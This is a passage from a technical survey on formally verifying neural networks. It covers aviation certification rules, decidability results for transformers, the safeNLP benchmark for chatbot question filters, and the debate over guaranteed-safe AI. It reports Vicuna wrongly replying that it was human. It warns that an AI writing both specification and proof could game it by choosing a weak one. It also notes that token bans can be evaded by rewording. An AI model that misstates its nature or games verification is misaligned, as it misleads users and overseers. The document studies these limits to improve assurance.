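In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects, including defined requirements, verification, robustness testing, control over software versions and a clear link to the safety assessment. EASA also suggests asking applicants whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper does not mention formal methods. A proved property could be part of the verification evidence, but the link to the safety assessment would still be needed.

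According to the same paper, a tool needs formal approval, known as qualification, if a safety-related activity relies on its unchecked output, but may not need it if someone fully and independently checks that output. EASA applies this to AI-based tools, but the reasoning also suits verifiers, because an assessor who accepts a proof without a checkable certificate is relying on unchecked output.

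EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period ended in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The European organisation EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing ED-324, also called ARP6983, an industry standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning. They aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information by mid-2027. Longuet and colleagues note that the draft calls local robustness "stability". A proof of local robustness would therefore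 address a concept the draft recognises, though the standard may not require a proof.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only standard in the table devoted to formal methods. It covers how to select, apply and manage them when assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding. Robustness is narrower than safety, so following the standard does not show that the properties cover every hazard.

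Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It does not specify how providers must show this, so they can offer proofs, test results or both. These duties apply to aircraft indirectly, because Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law and EASA has proposed specifications in response to the relevant part of the Act. Outside aviation, an assessor should check which version of the Act applies, because the EU Council approved changes to some AI rules in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

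The position in the United States is also unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne machine learning with confidence. An applicant who wants to rely on output properties should therefore ask the authority early which objectives those properties can support. EASA's September paper recommends early, non-binding technical discussions for such questions.

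## Language models and general-purpose systems

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program uses these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is therefore a classification with a very large number of labels, such as 50,257 for GPT-2 (2019).

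If the program always picks the token with the highest score, "never emit token t" is a forbidden-label condition like those for road signs:

y_t < max of y_j over all other tokens j

Most chatbots instead draw the next token at random, using the softmax probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the specification has to limit the probability of t rather than forbid t entirely. If t has a probability of at most one in a million each time the network runs, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains it with a probability of at most one in a thousand. If the program draws only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens, the specification can rule t out by requiring that at least 40 other tokens always score higher.

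The program can enforce such a ban without a verifier by deleting the score of t before it picks a token, but it is harder to determine what the ban achieves.

### Why a condition on tokens says little about harm

Whether a language model's output causes harm depends on the whole text, who reads it and what they do next. If a developer bans the token "bomb" so that a model cannot explain how to build one, the model can still spell the word with smaller tokens, switch to another language or write "the device". The ban also interferes with harmless text, such as an essay on the Second World War. A longer list of banned tokens has the same two problems. "Take two tablets every four hours" contains only harmless tokens, but it can be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a small child.

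A language model produces one token per run, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a condition on a whole answer covers many runs. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so the harmful ones could in principle be listed, but nobody has a formula that defines them, just as nobody has one for images of pedestrians. A developer could train a second classifier to recognise harmful texts and require that the model never produce one that it flags, but the classifier's errors would then carry over into what a proof guarantees.

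Some conditions on text are easy to state. For example, an answer must not contain a certain password, or an agent (a language model that sends commands to other programs) must not request a payment above 100 euros. Ordinary software can check each answer or command before it takes effect, which is much simpler than proving that the model always meets the condition. Whoever writes the specification still has to consider sequences of commands, since an agent limited to 100 euros per payment can make 50 payments. A limit on the daily total would prevent that.

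The predicate is therefore hard to state. It is also hard to check, even when it is as clear as "token t never has the highest score", because it has to hold for every text that someone might enter.

### What is proved about recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Bollig covers the emptiness problem for these networks, which is to decide whether the network accepts any input sequence. If "accept" means "violate the predicate", the problem is to decide whether a counterexample of any length exists. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every recurrent network.

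A recurrent network that computes with exact numbers can use a single neuron as unlimited memory. A neuron that holds s can store another binary digit b by computing (s + b)/2, and it can repeat this forever. With this memory, a recurrent network can imitate any computer program, so no general method can tell whether an arbitrary network of this kind will ever produce a given output. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. A network with 100 neurons of 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 states, so the question is decidable in principle, though there are far too many states to try them all. For a fixed number of steps, engineers can unroll the recurrent network into a feedforward one that contains a copy of it for each step.

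Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all the positions in a text together. For each position, an operation called attention assigns a weight to every position and sums the weighted values. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. An encoder is a transformer that reads a text and, in their paper, returns a single number. One of their examples is a requirement that every key in an accepted text be followed immediately by a permitted value. A counterexample is an accepted text containing a key that is not immediately followed by a permitted value.

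| Texts and arithmetic | Can a program always find the answer? |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact numbers | No |
| Any length, with precision that grows slowly with the length | No |
| Length limited to n tokens | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-complete |
| Any length, fixed number of bits | Yes, but the general problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

The first two results also assume that attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas most real transformers spread it with softmax. They further assume that a small ReLU network helps compute the attention scores, and that the encoder receives, for each position i, both i and the sum of all numbers up to i. The proof uses these features to build encoders that accept a text only if it describes a correct solution to a tiling puzzle, and no program can determine for every such puzzle whether it has a solution.

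Deployed language models have limited text lengths and fixed-width numbers, so these undecidability results do not apply to them. Most are also decoders, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, and the theorems as stated do not cover decoders. The NEXPTIME-hardness result in the last row is more relevant. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no fast general method, whereas for NP-complete problems such a method is only very unlikely. Checking every text is also infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Like NP-completeness, NEXPTIME-hardness concerns only the worst case.

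### The size of transformer that verifiers handle

The vision transformers in the annual verification competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers kept the vision transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification feasible. These vision transformers label small photographs correctly about 60 percent of the time. Each property allows every pixel to change by 1 on a scale of 255. In 2025, the best tool proved 125 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each.

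Tools can verify larger networks when few inputs vary. One benchmark, which uses generated images of a vehicle, includes transformers and has networks with up to 68 million parameters. Three tools settled all 21 of its cases in 2025, but only five input numbers vary, each within a small range.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that when a verifier splits a problem into cases, the adjustable slopes it stores for each neuron take up more memory than the network's weights. Spreading the weights over several processors, as they did, therefore does not remove the main bottleneck.

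### safeNLP: a box of sentences

The competition's safeNLP benchmark requires verifying only a small classifier placed after the large transformer. The classifier is meant to filter questions for a chatbot. One version recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which the chatbot must answer honestly. The other recognises medical questions, which the chatbot should not answer with its own advice.

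A separate filter is useful because instructions alone may not be enough. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) prompted Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed reply to every question about its identity. Vicuna scored 55 percent on a measure that combines missed questions and false alarms, compared with 93 percent for a small trained classifier. In at least five cases, Vicuna replied that it was human. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

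The benchmark turns a requirement about sentences into properties in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that the filter must catch, such as "Are you a robot?", and generate variants of it with typing errors, changed words and rephrasings by Vicuna.
2. Convert each variant into a vector of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a transformer trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. Such a vector is called an embedding.
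3. Find the smallest and largest value of each of the 30 numbers. These ranges form a box, which is the input set.
4. Require the classifier to give the label "catch" to every point in the box.

The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two scores, about 4,200 parameters in all. The output predicate is a single inequality:

CATCH > PASS

The benchmark contains 1,080 such boxes, chosen at random, each with a time limit of 20 seconds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved that the specification holds on 433 of them and found counterexamples in the other 647, although the designers had trained both classifiers on boxes of this kind.

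These 647 counterexamples are embeddings, and they may not correspond to actual questions that the filter would miss. Suppose the embeddings had only two numbers and three variants landed at (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). The box around them would include the corner (0.4, 0.6), which may not correspond to any sentence. An engineer can convert an aircraft counterexample back into feet and radians, but there is no way to convert an arbitrary embedding back into a sentence, so nobody can read the counterexample and judge whether it matters.

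The proofs are similarly limited because they cover the classifier but not Sentence-BERT, the 22-million-parameter model that computes each sentence's embedding. A proof about a box of embeddings applies to a new question only if the question's embedding falls inside that box.

### How well the boxes represent sentences

To measure how often this happens, Casadio and colleagues generated new variants of the original sentences, about 144,500 for the identity questions and 11,200 for the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside at least one box. They compared boxes built from variants, as in safeNLP, with cubes of a fixed size around each original sentence. The table also shows how many boxes a fast, incomplete verifier could prove for a network without special training.

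| Input sets | Identity: new variants inside | Identity: boxes proved | Medical: new variants inside | Medical: boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes extending 0.005 each way | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes extending 0.05 each way | 38.47% | 0% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Boxes built from variants | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The smallest cubes have the highest proof rate but offer the least protection, containing only 10 of the 11,209 new variants of the medical questions. The boxes built from variants have a higher proof rate and contain more new variants than cubes of similar volume. With a complete verifier and networks trained on such boxes, the proof rate rises to 45 percent for identity questions and 82 percent for medical ones.

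Even so, more than half of the new variants fall outside every box. The percentages in the table also count boxes that no verifier proved. The new variants are mostly the original sentences with a letter swapped or a word dropped, so questions that users phrase in their own way may fall outside the boxes more often.

The paper later reports that the proved boxes contain 21.65 percent of the identity variants and 70.6 percent of the medical ones. These appear to be the variants the researchers used to build the boxes, so the figures mainly reflect the share of boxes the verifier proved (21.89 and 73.47 percent) and provide little evidence about new sentences.

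A box can also include sentences that don't belong in it. Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. Two people each checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings per topic. They judged that 78 and 70 percent of the identity questions kept their label, and 88 and 74 percent of the medical ones. A wrongly included sentence only makes this filter refuse unnecessarily, but the same error in a filter that certifies questions as harmless could let a dangerous one through.

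Direct evidence of wrong sentences inside proved boxes is rare. In the worst case, 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a wrong sentence, such as a variant of "Are you a chump?". But the test could find only wrong sentences that were in its own collection.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal guarantees for much more powerful systems. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

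The condition thus applies to the predicted consequences of an output rather than to the output itself. If W(a) stands for everything the model predicts could follow from action a, the requirement is

W(a) lies inside the safe set for every action a that the system takes

One way to meet this requirement is to have the AI submit a proof with each plan and have a small program reject any plan whose proof fails. Nobody then has to verify the transformer that wrote the plan, so its size no longer matters. The hard part becomes getting W and the safe set right.

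Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this difficulty is too great to overcome. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusion applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. Dickson expects models to be good enough only for rough approximations over short periods. The most serious threats involve human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model and measure in enough detail. For example, proving that the products of a machine that makes DNA to order never harm anyone would require a world model that could predict the effect of any DNA sequence on a person.

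Supporters can reply that the specification could leave out harm to people and instead require the machine to make only sequences that an authorised laboratory has approved with a digital signature. That condition is precise, and software can check it. The laboratory must still make the hard judgement about biology, and the proof does not cover that judgement. This approach works best where dangerous actions pass through a few controllable points. It helps less with persuasion or bad advice, because a chatbot can cause that kind of harm with ordinary text.

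Another reply is that engineers already rely on imperfect models. A world model can include a range of possibilities instead of one prediction, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup system when observations contradict the model. These measures make certainty about the model unnecessary, but only for errors that the monitor detects in time. If the range is too wide, every useful action also looks unsafe.

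Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's check of climb-and-descend networks gives both sides some support. Their method has all three parts of the framework, with equations of motion as the world model and the absence of near collisions as the specification. But only two of the eight networks passed, and the guarantee for those two does not hold if the intruder climbs or descends. An aircraft encounter is also far simpler to model than an economy or an epidemic.

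### What recent projects have delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Results from 2025 and 2026 that combine a model, a specification and a proof still concern narrow systems. Kaulen and colleagues describe the cersyve benchmark of safety certificates, in which the systems have states of two to six numbers and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. The best tool proved six of the benchmark's twelve properties and refuted the other six.

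Progress has been faster in software, where the world model is nearly exact because a programming language can have precise rules. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and on 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. AI systems have improved quickly since then.

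Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI Will Make Formal Verification Go Mainstream*, explains how AI could make formal verification less expensive. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. If AI writes such proofs cheaply, the main remaining task is to write the right specification. A small trusted program checks the finished proof, so the AI that wrote it need not be reliable.

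A proof checker can verify a proof, but no comparable tool exists for checking the specification. AI can draft a specification, but a proof checker accepts a true statement about an empty input set as readily as a useful one. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can also succeed by choosing a weak specification. Someone who understands the hazard still has to review the specification.

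Making proofs easier to write also helps less with neural networks than with ordinary programs. A proof about a program can follow the programmer's reasoning, while a proof about a trained network may need a huge number of cases. Vibecheck's second place in 2026 suggests that AI can write better verifiers, but it cannot remove the worst-case limits.

In safeNLP, writing the specification is already harder than checking a network against it. Each of the 1,080 boxes takes at most 20 seconds to check, so checking them all takes at most six hours. Two people judged whether variants kept their labels, using 290 pairs of sentences, and their agreement was below satisfactory by the paper's own standard.
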